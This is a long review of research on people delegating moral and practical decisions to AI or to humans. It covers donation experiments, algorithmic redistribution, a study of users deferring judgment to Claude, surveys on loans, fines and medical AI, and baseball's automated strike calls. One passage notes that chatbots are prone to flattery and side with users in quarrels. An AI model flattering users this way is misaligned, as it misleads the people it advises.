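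People may admire an AI's answer when they read it beside a human's, and still trust the same words less when told that an AI wrote them. The ratings also concern advice that people are free to ignore. Most people in the surgery scenario wanted HealthComp to have this advisory role. Of 100 people, 64 wanted to hear its recommendation and 4 wanted it to decide.

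## Moral decisions people really handed over

In the surgery scenario, participants said who should decide about an imaginary child, a decision that would never have been theirs. Hüholt and Szech gave 5,639 people a moral decision of their own and let them pass it on. Most kept it, but more people gave it up when the alternative was an AI than when it was another person.

Each participant chose between donating $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net to protect one child, and $7 to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A supplements. Both donations lower the risk that young children die, and GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, ranks both organizations among the best places to give. Participants had 20 seconds to decide, and if they did nothing, the choice defaulted to the malaria donation. The choice did not affect their own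 pay, and the researchers paid out the donation for about one participant in ten.

Before choosing, participants could press a button to delegate the decision. Some could delegate to an AI and the others to a randomly drawn participant. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money. Participants knew nothing about the AI's quality, training or method, or about the other participant. The AI was a neural network that the researchers had trained on the choices of people who decided for themselves, so it imitated human decisions.

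### How many people delegated

Study 1 had 800 participants, mostly students at a technical university in Karlsruhe. Study 2 had about 4,840 participants in two samples, a German one that matched the population by age and gender and an American one that matched it by age, gender and ethnicity.

| Version of the decision | Delegated to a human | Delegated to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: choose which charity receives a donation | 4.5% | 17.7% |
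| Study 1: choose which donation to destroy | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| Study 1 overall | 6.75% | 17% |
| Study 2: real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Study 2: hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |
| Study 2 overall | 18.3% | 27.8% |

The two versions of Study 1 framed the same decision as a gain or a loss. In the loss version, each charity had a donation voucher and participants chose which one to destroy, so one charity still got its money and the other did not. Earlier research found that people hand over choices more readily when every option is bad, so Hüholt and Szech expected more delegation in the loss version, especially to the AI. The framing made no reliable difference. Delegation to a human rose from 4.5% to 9.0%, but this could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

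Study 2 varied whether the decision had consequences. In the hypothetical version, people said whether they would decide or delegate, knowing they would never have to pick a charity. The AI was the more popular delegate in both versions, by 14 percentage points when the donation was real and by 5 when it was not. Because the AI led even in the hypothetical version, real consequences alone cannot explain why these results differ from the surgery and drone scenarios.

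Participants might have avoided the human delegate because they did not want to burden a stranger. A follow-up with 592 Americans tested this by telling some of them that the other participant had already chosen and would not have to do anything. The rate of delegation to a human was 11.6% with this assurance and 11% without it, compared with 18.6% to the AI.

In every version, between 70% and 95% of participants kept the decision. This is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, because there is no agreed right answer and participants had no evidence that the AI would choose better. They also gave up nothing by keeping the decision, so the study can't show how much they valued it. Some may have kept it because they had a clear preference. In Study 2, 16.8% of those who found the choice very easy delegated it, compared with 41% of those who found it very difficult.

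### Shifting responsibility or trusting the AI

Earlier experiments had shown that people delegate moral decisions to other people partly to shift responsibility. Hüholt and Szech argue that an AI makes this easier. A person who hands a moral choice to a randomly drawn stranger has little excuse beyond not wanting to face it, but someone who hands it to an AI without being told how good it is can believe that the AI is better suited to the task. Economists call such useful ambiguity "moral wiggle room".

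The comparison of real and hypothetical decisions gives this argument some support. A real donation brings real responsibility, and people delegated to the AI more often when the donation was real (29.7%, against 25.9% when it was hypothetical). But they delegated to a human less often (15.9% against 20.7%), which the researchers had not predicted. If people only wanted to escape responsibility, both figures should have risen. Hüholt and Szech suggest that participants offered a human delegate may have felt that if a human was going to decide, they should do it themselves. The paper describes delegation to the AI as 40% less likely in the hypothetical version, but that figure compares the change in delegation to the AI with the change in delegation to a human. The share delegating to the AI was about 13% lower.

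Participants also rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how much responsibility they wanted and felt, and how strongly they felt obliged to decide. Delegators gave lower ratings than people who kept the decision, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Most of the extra difference came from the people who kept the decision. The regression implies that they averaged about 4.1 when the alternative was an AI and 4.0 when it was a human, while delegators averaged about 3.1 with an AI and 3.2 with a human. It is unclear whether delegating lowered people's sense of responsibility or whether people who felt less responsible delegated more.

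The best evidence that people adjusted their beliefs comes from Study 2, in which everyone rated, from 1 to 5, how well an AI could make decisions like this one and moral decisions in general.

| Delegate on offer | Real donation | Hypothetical donation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI | 2.81 | 2.63 |
| A human | 2.47 | 2.47 |

Participants were randomly assigned to the versions, so the groups should have started with the same opinions. People thought better of AI when they could delegate to one, and better still when the decision was real, which is when they would most need a justification. The effect is small, and even the highest group average is below the middle of the scale. People who delegated to the AI rated it at about 3.5, although some of them probably already thought well of AI.

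Another possible explanation for these ratings is that people who learn that a university will let an AI allocate real donations may reasonably conclude that the AI is competent, while a hypothetical question gives them less reason to think so. Telling participants that the AI copies other participants' choices would help to separate the two explanations. If people delegate to the AI because they think it is wiser than other participants, learning this should make it less appealing.

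The reasons people gave suggest, at least on the surface, that they delegated more to the AI because they trusted it. In Study 1, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision, compared with 1 of the 27 who delegated to a human. Almost equal numbers mentioned handing over responsibility, 13 of those who chose the AI and 12 of those who chose a human. Most of the extra delegation to the AI therefore came from people who said it would choose better. They had no information to base this on, so it may have been an excuse, but many people also assume software is good at comparing charities.

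The wish to avoid responsibility may be stronger when a decision is selfish. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, participants divided $10 between themselves and another person. About 35% chose to involve ChatGPT, which told the other person how to collect the money, although this made the experiment much longer. Those who involved it gave away significantly less than those who did not. The researchers infer that the AI made it morally easier to be selfish, but people who already planned to give little may have been more likely to choose it.

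### Choosing who divides the money

People may also prefer a machine when the decision affects them. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) had participants earn tokens from a coin toss, a counting task and an intelligence puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. Participants were then paired and saw what both had earned. Each chose whether a human third party or an algorithm would decide whether to redistribute the tokens within the pair. If the two disagreed, one person's choice applied at random.

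The human was an uninvolved participant who received a flat fee and was told to decide fairly. Participants read that the algorithm would apply decision patterns from a survey in which several hundred people had said what they thought was fair. It turned the survey answers into probabilities. For example, if 76% of respondents had left a certain kind of earnings alone, the algorithm left those earnings alone 76% of the time.

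The experiment had 212 participants, nearly all of them students. Of these, 192 played for tokens and made six choices each, and they chose the algorithm 63.6% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan thought people might choose it because it was unbiased, so they introduced a possible source of bias in the human decider. Everyone had said at the start which of two paintings they preferred. In one version, the human decider and both members of the pair could see these preferences, so the human might favor someone with the same taste. This made almost no difference, as people chose the algorithm 63.9% of the time when the human knew their preference and 63.3% when the human did not.

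Participants later saw each decision and rated its fairness and their happiness with it on seven-point scales. After accounting for the outcome, they rated decisions by humans about a quarter of a point higher on both. The phrase "much happier" in the headline of Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* overstates a difference of this size. In an alternative analysis that also adjusted for age, gender and general trust, the advantage of human decisions shrank to between 0.1 and 0.2 points and was no longer reliable.

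The quality of a decision mattered more than who made it. Some decisions followed no recognizable principle of fairness, such as redistributing what people had earned through effort but not what they had won by luck. These decisions lowered the fairness rating by 1.4 points and the happiness rating by 0.8, whether a human or the algorithm had made them. The algorithm made them 13% of the time, compared with 3% for humans, because it handled luck, effort and talent separately. Participants accepted decisions that departed from their own idea of fairness as long as those decisions followed some consistent principle.

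Participants in this experiment could not divide the money themselves, which removes one of the main reasons for keeping a decision. The result shows that many people do not insist on a human judge when they cannot decide for themselves. The comparison also favored the algorithm in one respect, since it drew on the opinions of hundreds of people and the alternative was a single stranger. A participant who wanted to avoid one person's odd idea of fairness had good reason to choose the algorithm. Chugunova and Luhan found no link between the choice and participants' general willingness to take risks, but a general question about risk may not capture this worry.

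Participants were no happier with the result when they got the decider they wanted. Those who could choose were also no happier than other groups who were simply assigned a human or an algorithm. Ratings depended mostly on how much money participants received, so a small benefit from choosing could have gone unnoticed. Still, the right to pick a judge seems to have mattered less to these participants than the right to make a choice mattered to many people in the experiments that measured its monetary value.

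### Handing judgment to a chatbot

Participants in laboratory studies delegate because an experimenter offers them the option. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for people who delegate unprompted, analyzing 1.5 million conversations that users had with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

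To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model removed those of little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on several scales, two of which concern delegation. One measured how far the user left moral judgments to the chatbot. A moderate case might be a user who asks whether they are a good person, and a severe case one who trusts only the chatbot's ethical guidance. The other measured how far the user left value-laden decisions and actions to the chatbot, for example by asking what to do at every step of a relationship or by sending messages it had written.

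| What the user handed over | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Personal decisions and actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These figures are approximate shares of all conversations, taken from Anthropic's summary of the research. Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings, but on a four-level scale one level can be the difference between mild and moderate. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

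Most conversations gave people no reason to hand over their moral authority, so the low rates do not show that they guard it. About 40% of conversations involved software development. Among those about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% were moderate or severe on at least one of the study's scales, which also covered chatbots reinforcing false beliefs. Users typically asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and the chatbot answered with a verdict, which they rarely disputed.

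Asking for advice is much more common than giving up judgment. In a separate sample from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that users asked what they should do in their personal lives in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations, or 6%. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to change jobs and then thinks it over still makes the decision. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to others can be harmless, and they call their categories "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or does next.

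In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe delegation of judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when the conversation showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent the chatbot's messages to partners or relatives and then wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. Low ratings are to be expected in these cases, however, because the researchers identified them partly by such expressions of regret.

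The high ratings are weak evidence that people want to be told what to do. Chatbots are prone to flattery, and a user who only wanted agreement would give a thumbs up to one that took their side in a quarrel. The ratings also apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that handed the question back to them. Still, the ratings count against the idea that people find moral judgments from a machine repugnant, since at least some people seek them out and are pleased with them at the time.

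### Why deciders differ from bystanders

The claim that people insist on human moral authority could mean that they want to make moral decisions themselves, or that they want some human to make them. The donation experiments fit the first reading, since most people kept the choice, but they fit the second much less well. If people who were reluctant to choose still thought that a human had to, they should have been more willing to delegate to another participant than to an AI. Study 2 randomly offered each participant one of these two delegates, and its results imply that at least 9% would hand the decision to an AI but not to another person. The true share could be higher, because some participants may have been willing to delegate only to a person, and nobody had both delegates to choose from.

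Delegating a moral decision to a machine spares the decider a difficult choice and possibly some of the blame. A bystander has no choice to make, so gets no such relief, and may want a person to blame if things go wrong. Other people's reactions can either discourage or encourage delegating to a machine, according to research that Hüholt and Szech review. Gogoll and Uhl found that observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than for delegating to a human. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl found that when a delegated task turned out badly, observers punished the person who delegated it less if the delegate was a machine. Someone who expects a bad outcome therefore has a reason to choose the machine.

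A person could, without contradiction, want a human to decide their own case and still want to hand other people's cases to a machine. The preference for human authority therefore seems to be partly a demand people make of others. In Freisinger and Schneider's study of a fictional layoff decision, the people affected preferred a human when the decider was acting on their own behalf. In interviews, the main reason for delegating to an AI was relief from responsibility.

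The difference in roles may explain only part of the gap. Bigman and Gray's onlookers compared a machine with a doctor, an officer or a committee, whereas the only human to whom people with a donation to make could delegate was a random participant. Some of those who chose the AI might have preferred a doctor or a charity expert. Opinions about AI may also have changed since 2018, as millions of people have become used to asking chatbots for advice. An experiment that put the same people in both roles, with the same human and machine to choose from, would show how much of the gap comes from the role.

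People affected by a decision also do not always want a human to make it. The job seekers in the study by Wang and colleagues did want a human, but most of the participants who had tokens at stake chose the algorithm. In the token decisions, a human had no individual circumstances to weigh, because the human and the algorithm both worked from the same few numbers.

These findings also matter for human-in-the-loop systems, where a machine recommends and a person approves or can overrule. This arrangement is supposed to keep moral responsibility with the person. Hüholt and Szech warn that it may fail if the person would rather not have the responsibility and can persuade themselves that the machine's judgment is better. An official might then approve whatever the machine recommends, and the people affected would not really have a human deciding their case.

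## Traffic fines, loans and diagnoses when the machine offers an advantage

In the token experiment, the algorithm saved people neither money nor time. Banks and courts usually adopt machines because they are cheaper, faster or more accurate, and customers may share in those gains. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch asked 3,971 Americans to choose between a human and a machine decider when the machine offered such advantages.

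Each respondent imagined one of four decisions: whether they would win a coffee shop's gift card for best customer, pay a fine for not quite stopping at a stop sign, get a $20,000 car loan, or join a trial of a promising drug for a rare blood disorder. Survey software randomly assigned the case to a human or an algorithm. It then described both, randomly varying their price, speed and accuracy, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch. Respondents couldn't decide their own case, so wanting to do so can't explain their answers. The choices were hypothetical, and the respondents, who earned 50 cents each through an online marketplace for small tasks, answered before ChatGPT existed.

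When price and speed were the same and the accuracy of both deciders was unknown, 65% of respondents chose the human. Across all versions of the survey, however, 52% chose the algorithm, and Bambauer and Risch conclude that consumers prefer algorithms for a range of everyday decisions. That average depends on the survey's design, because the algorithm was cheaper in half of the versions and faster in half, while the human was never cheaper or faster.

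| | Same speed | Algorithm faster |
|---|---|---|
| Same price | 38% | 47% |
| Algorithm cheaper | 57% | 66% |

Each figure is the share of people who chose the algorithm, averaged across the different descriptions of accuracy they read. The overall 52% is the average of these four figures, and it would have been lower if the human had sometimes been cheaper or faster.

### Price, defaults and the kind of decision

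When the algorithm was cheaper, a loan cost 3% interest if the algorithm approved it and 5% if a human did, and a traffic fine was $200 from the algorithm and $300 from a human. When the algorithm was faster, it answered in two hours instead of five days. Among people who had read that algorithms were inaccurate and humans accurate, 34% chose the algorithm when it was cheaper, compared with 17% when the price was the same.

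Bambauer and Risch call price the strongest influence, but their tables don't clearly support this. The lower price raised the share choosing the algorithm from 43% to 62%, while describing the algorithm as accurate instead of inaccurate raised it from 37% to 66%. Which matters more depends on the size of the discount and the accuracy gap, and the survey tested only one of each.

The initial random assignment had about as much effect as price. 62% of those assigned to the algorithm ended up with it, compared with 42% of those assigned to a human. Anyone who firmly believed that humans should decide would have switched to a human, so many of these preferences must have been weak. Some respondents may also have taken the assignment as a recommendation. Either way, if a court sent cases to a machine and let people opt out, few objections would be weak evidence of what people wanted.

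The share of respondents who chose the algorithm was 58% for the loan, 56% for the gift card, 50% for the drug trial and 44% for the traffic fine. These results fit poorly with Bambauer and Risch's inference that people want a human more as the stakes rise, because a car loan and a possibly life-saving drug matter more than a $250 fine, and the algorithm was more popular for both. In a pilot study, people were also no more likely to want a human for a criminal prosecution than for the traffic offense. A better explanation may be that only the traffic case required a judgment about whether the respondent had done wrong, which resembles the moral decisions that Bigman and Gray studied. Drivers who know they didn't fully stop may also prefer a human because they hope for leniency.

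One decision in the survey had real but tiny stakes. The software rejected people who failed an attention-check question, and they lost their 50 cents. More than twenty of them contacted the researchers and asked for a human to overrule it. They complained only after the software ruled against them, so this is better evidence about appeals than about who people think should decide first.

### Reading that the algorithm is more accurate

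Some respondents read that the algorithm was more accurate than the human. The survey described the past performance of each as "fairly accurate", "fairly inaccurate" or unknown, and used all nine combinations.

| | Algorithm inaccurate | Algorithm unknown | Algorithm accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human inaccurate | 52% | 69% | 79% |
| Human unknown | 33% | 50% | 63% |
| Human accurate | 26% | 42% | 55% |

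These are again the shares who chose the algorithm. When it was accurate and the human was not, 79% chose it, but it was often cheaper or faster as well. The statistical model that Bambauer and Risch report makes it possible to estimate the share without those extras. In the model, each fact about the deciders multiplies the odds of choosing the algorithm, meaning the share who choose it divided by the share who don't. With nothing known about accuracy and equal price and speed, the odds are 35 to 65, or about 0.53. An inaccurate human multiplies them by 2.45 and an accurate algorithm by 1.83:

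0.53 × 2.45 × 1.83 ≈ 2.4

Odds of 2.4 mean that about 70% choose the algorithm and 30% choose the human. By the same calculation, 60% choose the human when both are accurate and 63% when both are inaccurate, close to the 60% and 64% that Bambauer and Risch report.

The share of people choosing the human started at 65% and changed very little when they learned that the two deciders were equally accurate. If people had chosen the human only because they assumed that humans make fewer mistakes, the split should have moved close to even. Bambauer and Risch suspect that both concern about errors and a principled preference for human judgment played a part. The wording leaves some room for doubt about the results, since two "fairly accurate" deciders needn't be equally good.

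Some of the 30% who would keep the less accurate human have reasons other than principle. Among people assigned to an inaccurate human, 28.5% stayed, but only 13% of those assigned to an accurate algorithm switched to an inaccurate human. The algorithm was often cheaper or faster in these cases too, so 13% is probably too low an estimate of how many people would insist on a less accurate human. Of those assigned to an accurate human, 17% switched to an inaccurate algorithm, some for the price and some perhaps through carelessness. The share who would insist on a less accurate human is probably between 13% and 30%.

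Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used numbers because labels like "fairly accurate" can't show how much better the machine has to be. About 9,000 Americans compared pairs of deciders, in some cases a human and an algorithm, for bank loans or for releasing defendants before trial. A table showed how often each decider's borrowers defaulted or its released defendants committed crimes, and how often it wrongly turned down or jailed white and minority people.

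When the numbers were equal, people chose the human 4.3 percentage points more often for loans and 7.6 points more often for pretrial release. Each extra point on a decider's default rate reduced its support by about 4.3 points, and each extra point on its crime rate reduced it by about 1.1. So a default rate at most one point lower, or a crime rate at most about seven points lower, would have been enough for an algorithm to offset the preference for a human. That preference varied a great deal between respondents, so there may be strong preferences in both directions behind the small average. The average also looks much smaller than the 65 to 35 split in the other survey, perhaps because respondents pay less attention to a row labeled "human" or "algorithm" in a table full of error rates.

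### Describing the deciders in six countries

An institution that introduces a new machine may have no track record to show, only a description of how the machine works. Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025), in *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, tested how such a description affects people's choices. They asked nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. Participants chose between a human and an algorithm after receiving a brief account of the human's expertise, the data behind the algorithm, both, or neither.

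A strong majority preferred the human in every country. Reading about the human's expertise raised that majority by 3 points, reading about the algorithm's data cut it by 11, and reading both cut it by 8. The combined effect equals the sum of the separate ones, so people seem to have given each account the same weight whether or not they read the other. The account of the human's expertise had little effect, presumably because most people already assume that a doctor or an official is qualified.

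Two of the three researchers had earlier found more enthusiasm for algorithms, including the even split reported in *In Praise of Computation*. Sunstein and Reisch (*Do People Like Algorithms?*, 2023) also found that a brief account of the data produced a large shift toward the algorithm, but called this work highly preliminary. The newer study is better evidence of public opinion because its samples are nationally representative.

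Kaiser and colleagues conclude that information alone has a relatively modest effect. Their conclusion applies to information about what goes into a decision, and may not hold for information about how well the decisions turn out. Someone who reads that an algorithm draws on thousands of past cases has a reason to expect good results, but no evidence of them.

Experience with algorithms mattered more than any other characteristic measured. People who had had good experiences with algorithms reportedly preferred them to humans, reversing the usual pattern. This fits the performance explanation, though people who already like algorithms probably use them more and remember them more favorably.

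### How much accuracy a human doctor is worth

Insisting on a human is riskier for a patient whose doctor is less accurate than for a borrower whose bank clerk is slower. *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge, 2019) nevertheless found that people were reluctant to use AI for prevention, diagnosis and treatment. In its first experiment, people could sign up for a free diagnosis of their stress level. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* (2026) reports that 40% signed up when a human would make the diagnosis and 26% when a computer would, although both were equally accurate.

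Three further experiments varied accuracy. Participants compared a human provider with either another human or an AI on a scale from 1 to 7, where scores above 4 favored the second provider. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, highlighted the averages for the comparisons with an AI.

| Service | AI slightly better than the human | AI much better than the human |
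|---|---|---|
| Skin cancer screening | 4.64 | 5.97 |
| Emergency triage | 4.75 | 5.54 |
| Pacemaker implant | 5.25 | 5.48 |

All six averages are above 4, so participants preferred a better AI to a worse human. Longoni and colleagues had described the same data as resistance to AI, because people favored a better human over a worse human even more strongly. Both readings can be true, since participants gave weight to the machine's advantage, but less than they gave to a human's. In their reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) agree that accuracy and cost can outweigh the preference for a human.

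Longoni and colleagues measured that trade-off in their fourth experiment. Participants repeatedly chose among three providers that varied in type (human or robotic), accuracy (81%, 84% or 87%) and cost ($20, $40 or $60). The weights estimated from these choices were −29.78 for a robotic provider relative to a human one, 26.54 for accuracy and −2.24 for cost. Comparing these weights directly, the researchers call provider type the most important feature and accuracy a close second.

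The comparison depends on the units, which the published table doesn't state. Dividing 29.78 by 2.24 makes a human provider worth 13.3 units of cost. If a unit were a $20 step, people would pay about $266 extra for a human in a service that costs at most $60. If it were a dollar, they would pay about $13, which is far more believable. Suppose that the accuracy figure is also for a single percentage point. Then

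value of a human provider = 29.78 / 26.54 ≈ 1.1 percentage points of accuracy

and the six-point range in the experiment mattered about five times as much as having a human. If the figure is for a three-point step instead, the human is worth 3.4 points, and if it covers the whole range, 6.7. Under any of these readings, a machine that was right 7 points more often at the same price would win over the average participant. Individuals differed widely, since the standard deviation of the weight on provider type (52.23) was nearly twice its average. Some would have given up much more accuracy for a human, and a sizable minority probably preferred the robot.

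### The fear of being treated as average

Longoni and colleagues attribute this resistance mainly to what they call uniqueness neglect. Patients see AI care as "suited to treat an average patient", Longoni and Morewedge write in an article quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Despite diagnostic advances, patients still wary of AI*. The later experiments by Longoni and colleagues support this account. Resistance was stronger among people who considered themselves more unique than others. It disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalized, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a human provider's decision.

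Participants objected to a machine treating them but not to one treating other patients. Someone who disliked machines as such would object in both cases, so the participants seem to have doubted that the machine would get good results for them. An overall accuracy rate can't resolve that doubt. Suppose a machine is right for 95% of typical patients and 70% of unusual ones, and a fifth of patients are unusual. Its overall accuracy is 90%, while a doctor is right 85% of the time for both groups. A patient who thinks she has an even chance of being unusual expects the machine to be right for her 82.5% of the time, so she prefers the doctor.

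Her reasoning is sound, but she may be overestimating her chance of being unusual. In this example, the machine is the better choice for anyone whose chance of being unusual is below 40%, and only 20% of patients are unusual. If most patients see themselves as exceptions, most of them are wrong and will get worse care by insisting on the doctor. A hospital could respond by reporting the machine's accuracy for patients of a similar age and medical history. That should satisfy people who worry about errors, but it may not satisfy people who want somebody to pay attention to them. The experiment with personalized care suggests that worry about errors is the stronger motive, since describing the care as personalized removed the resistance even though a machine still provided it. The meta-analysis that MIT Sloan summarizes also links this worry to aversion to AI outside medicine.

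### What patients say now

Few of these participants were ill. Donner, Knauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality*, studied 36 people about to have a hip replaced in Berlin, during the conversation in which patients learn about the operation and its risks. A doctor answered the first 12 patients' questions. For the other 24, the doctor typed the questions into ChatGPT and read its answers aloud. For 12 of those 24, ChatGPT could also use the hospital's document about the procedure.

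In all three groups, most patients said they would rather have a human doctor who gave less accurate information than a more accurate AI on its own. Patients who had used ChatGPT had some reason to be wary. It made fabricated or misleading statements in 15 of 39 answers without the hospital's document and in 5 of 52 with it, though doctors corrected these before the session ended. But the group that never used ChatGPT had the same preference, and patients' general attitude to AI did not affect it.

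This seems to contradict the experiments in which patients chose the more accurate AI. One difference is the task, since before an operation a patient may want reassurance and a chance to ask an awkward question as much as correct facts. Patients also weren't told how much less accurate the doctor would be, so they could imagine a trivial gap. The study had 36 patients and used a version of ChatGPT from May 2024, so it is only weak evidence that accuracy matters less in some conversations than in diagnosis.

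Larger studies find that patients generally welcome AI that assists a doctor. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (2025), 62% of about 12,650 patients felt positive about facilities that use AI to help with diagnosis. *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* (2025) reviews nine studies that compared care by doctors, by AI and by both. Most patients wanted both, though some were willing to trust AI alone, particularly when it was more accurate. In *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), all but three focus group members would choose a practice that used AI to investigate a suspected serious neurological disease, provided radiologists made the final diagnosis.

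These patients could keep the doctor without giving anything up. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine* also describes an experiment by Chen and Cui, however, in which 1,762 American adults trusted a physician less, and were less inclined to seek care, when the description mentioned AI assistance.

### How much of the preference information removes

The effect of information depends on what it is about. Describing the algorithm's data to respondents cut the majority for humans by 11 points in six countries. In the American survey, telling respondents that both deciders were equally accurate cut it by 5 points or less, while telling them that the algorithm was better cut the human's share from 65% to about 30%.

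The remaining 30% is close to the 28% who kept the less successful doctor in Bigman and Gray's surgery scenario, and to the third or so who kept the more error-prone human pilot in the drone experiment. The similarity may be partly a coincidence because the decisions are very different, and each figure includes people who were careless or did not believe what they read. Some of the holdouts may share the patients' fear of being an exception, while others may want a person who will listen to them and take responsibility for the result. Showing people how accurate the machine is for cases like their own would help tell these groups apart, since it addresses only the first concern.

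## Baseball umpires and a more accurate camera system

The surveys on fines, loans and medical care described a machine's accuracy in a few words or figures. In professional baseball, cameras measure accuracy, and players have worked under both human and machine decisions that affect their careers. These decisions are about pitches the batter doesn't swing at. The umpire behind home plate calls such a pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate roughly between the batter's knees and chest, and a ball if it missed. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him go to first base, called a walk.

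Major League Baseball (MLB) adopted the Automated Ball-Strike System (ABS) for its 2026 season. Twelve cameras around the field track each pitch, and the system compares the pitch with a rectangle above the middle of the plate. The rectangle is 17 inches wide, like the plate, and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height (MLB, 2025). For a six-foot batter, that is about 19 to 38.5 inches above the ground. A pitch is a strike if any part of the ball touches the rectangle.

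*The ABC's of ABS* (Eggers, 2026) gives the system's median error as less than 0.2 inches. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* puts umpires' accuracy in 2025 at a record 92.83%, which left 10.9 wrong calls per game. Nearly all of the errors came on pitches within a ball's width of the edge of the zone, where umpires were right 82.2% of the time, compared with 99.73% on pitches farther from the edge.

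### Two versions in the minor leagues

MLB tried the system in two forms in Triple-A, the level just below the major leagues. Under full automation, the system called every pitch and the umpire heard the result through an earpiece. Under the challenge system, the umpire made the calls and players could appeal a few of them to the machine. In early 2024, Triple-A teams played under full automation from Tuesday to Thursday and under the challenge system on weekends, so the same players used both within a week.

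The league surveyed team personnel and fans and reported the results in a June 2024 memo, according to ESPN's *ABS challenge system set to fully be used in Triple-A*.

| Preferred version | Team personnel, including players | Fans |
|---|---|---|
| Umpire calls, players may appeal to the machine | 61% | 47% |
| Umpire makes every call | 28% | 30% |
| Machine makes every call | 11% | 23% |

ESPN's figures count only first choices, so they don't establish its conclusion that both groups also preferred human umpires to full automation. If more than about 64% of the personnel who favored appeals had full automation as their second choice, a majority of personnel would have preferred full automation to the unaided umpire. Among fans, the threshold is about 57%. Support for a system in which a machine could overrule the umpire is clearer, at 72% of personnel and 70% of fans.

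After the memo, all Triple-A games switched to the challenge system. Rick Sweet, a minor league manager who had used both versions, told Eggers that full automation was "terrible", but that the challenge system had won him over. MLB then tried the challenge system in 288 major league spring training games in 2025 and surveyed fans. Among respondents, 72% said it had improved their experience of the game and 10% said it had made it worse. When asked what they wanted in future, 69% chose the challenge system and 31% chose human umpires. Full automation was not among the answers, and MLB did not say how many fans responded.

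A committee of six owners, four players and one umpire approved the challenge system in September 2025. Commissioner Rob Manfred said the players' strong preference for it over full automation was a key factor. He also said the system kept the umpire's role and the pace of the game while letting players correct mistakes at important moments.

Polls by outside organizations found less enthusiasm. Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* (2025) reports that 52% of MLB fans supported the system in 2023 and 47% in March 2025. Its *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026) reports that 42% were looking forward to it in March 2026. The wording changed between polls, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. In the 2026 poll, 73% of MLB fans accepted human error as part of umpiring, and 45% opposed a review of every pitch,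 compared with 31% in favor. But fans can accept errors without wanting them, and a review of every pitch may have sounded slow. In a Talker Research survey of Americans, reported by Scripps News (2026), 38% liked the new system, 20% did not, and 42% did not know what to think.

### The 2026 season

In MLB's version, each team starts with two appeals and keeps any that succeed. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher may appeal, and they must do so immediately and without help. Over the regular season, players appealed 10,557 calls, or 4.35 per game, and the system overturned 5,686 of them (54%), according to the Associated Press's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). Catchers won 59% of their appeals, batters 49% and pitchers 40%.

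Players appealed only about 3% of calls and picked ones that looked wrong, so the 54% doesn't measure how often umpires err. They also appealed doubtful calls when a lot depended on the outcome. In spring training in 2025, they appealed 1.9% of calls on the first pitch to a batter and won 57% of those appeals. With three balls and two strikes, when the next call would end the batter's turn, they appealed 6.9% and won 44%.

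FanGraphs had projected that appeals would correct 2.1 errors per game and raise accuracy from 92.8% to 94.2%. In 2026, they corrected about 2.3 per game. If umpires' own calls had been as accurate as in 2025, about 94.4% of final calls would have been right, leaving 8.6 errors per game. Actual accuracy may have been higher. Fox News (2026) reported in May, without giving a number, that umpires had become more accurate than ever, partly because they could ask the system's operator during a game whether their calls were drifting.

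Players and managers mostly liked the result. Steven Kwan, a Cleveland outfielder, told Eggers the system was "amazing". Some umpires had feared that it would disgrace their profession, but KTOP's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026) reported in July that only two umpires had lost more than two-thirds of the appeals against them. Dale Scott, a retired umpire, thought the system very successful but told Eggers that being corrected in real time would be hard.

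### Why players did not want the machine to call every pitch

By the machine's definition of a strike, full automation would have removed nearly all of the remaining errors. Players may have rejected it because they wanted a human in charge. Corbin Burnes, a pitcher who sat on the league's competition committee, said he saw no place for it and that many players liked the human element, according to theScore's *The robots are coming and MLBers prefer a challenge* (2024). But most players chose a system in which the machine decides every appeal. Someone who thought only a human should judge a player would have wanted umpires to make every call, as 28% of personnel did.

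The majority may have wanted players to have some control. In the forecasting experiments, people were much more willing to use a machine when they could slightly adjust its output. In baseball's appeals, players instead use a machine to correct a human, but they also have a limited way to change a decision that affects them.

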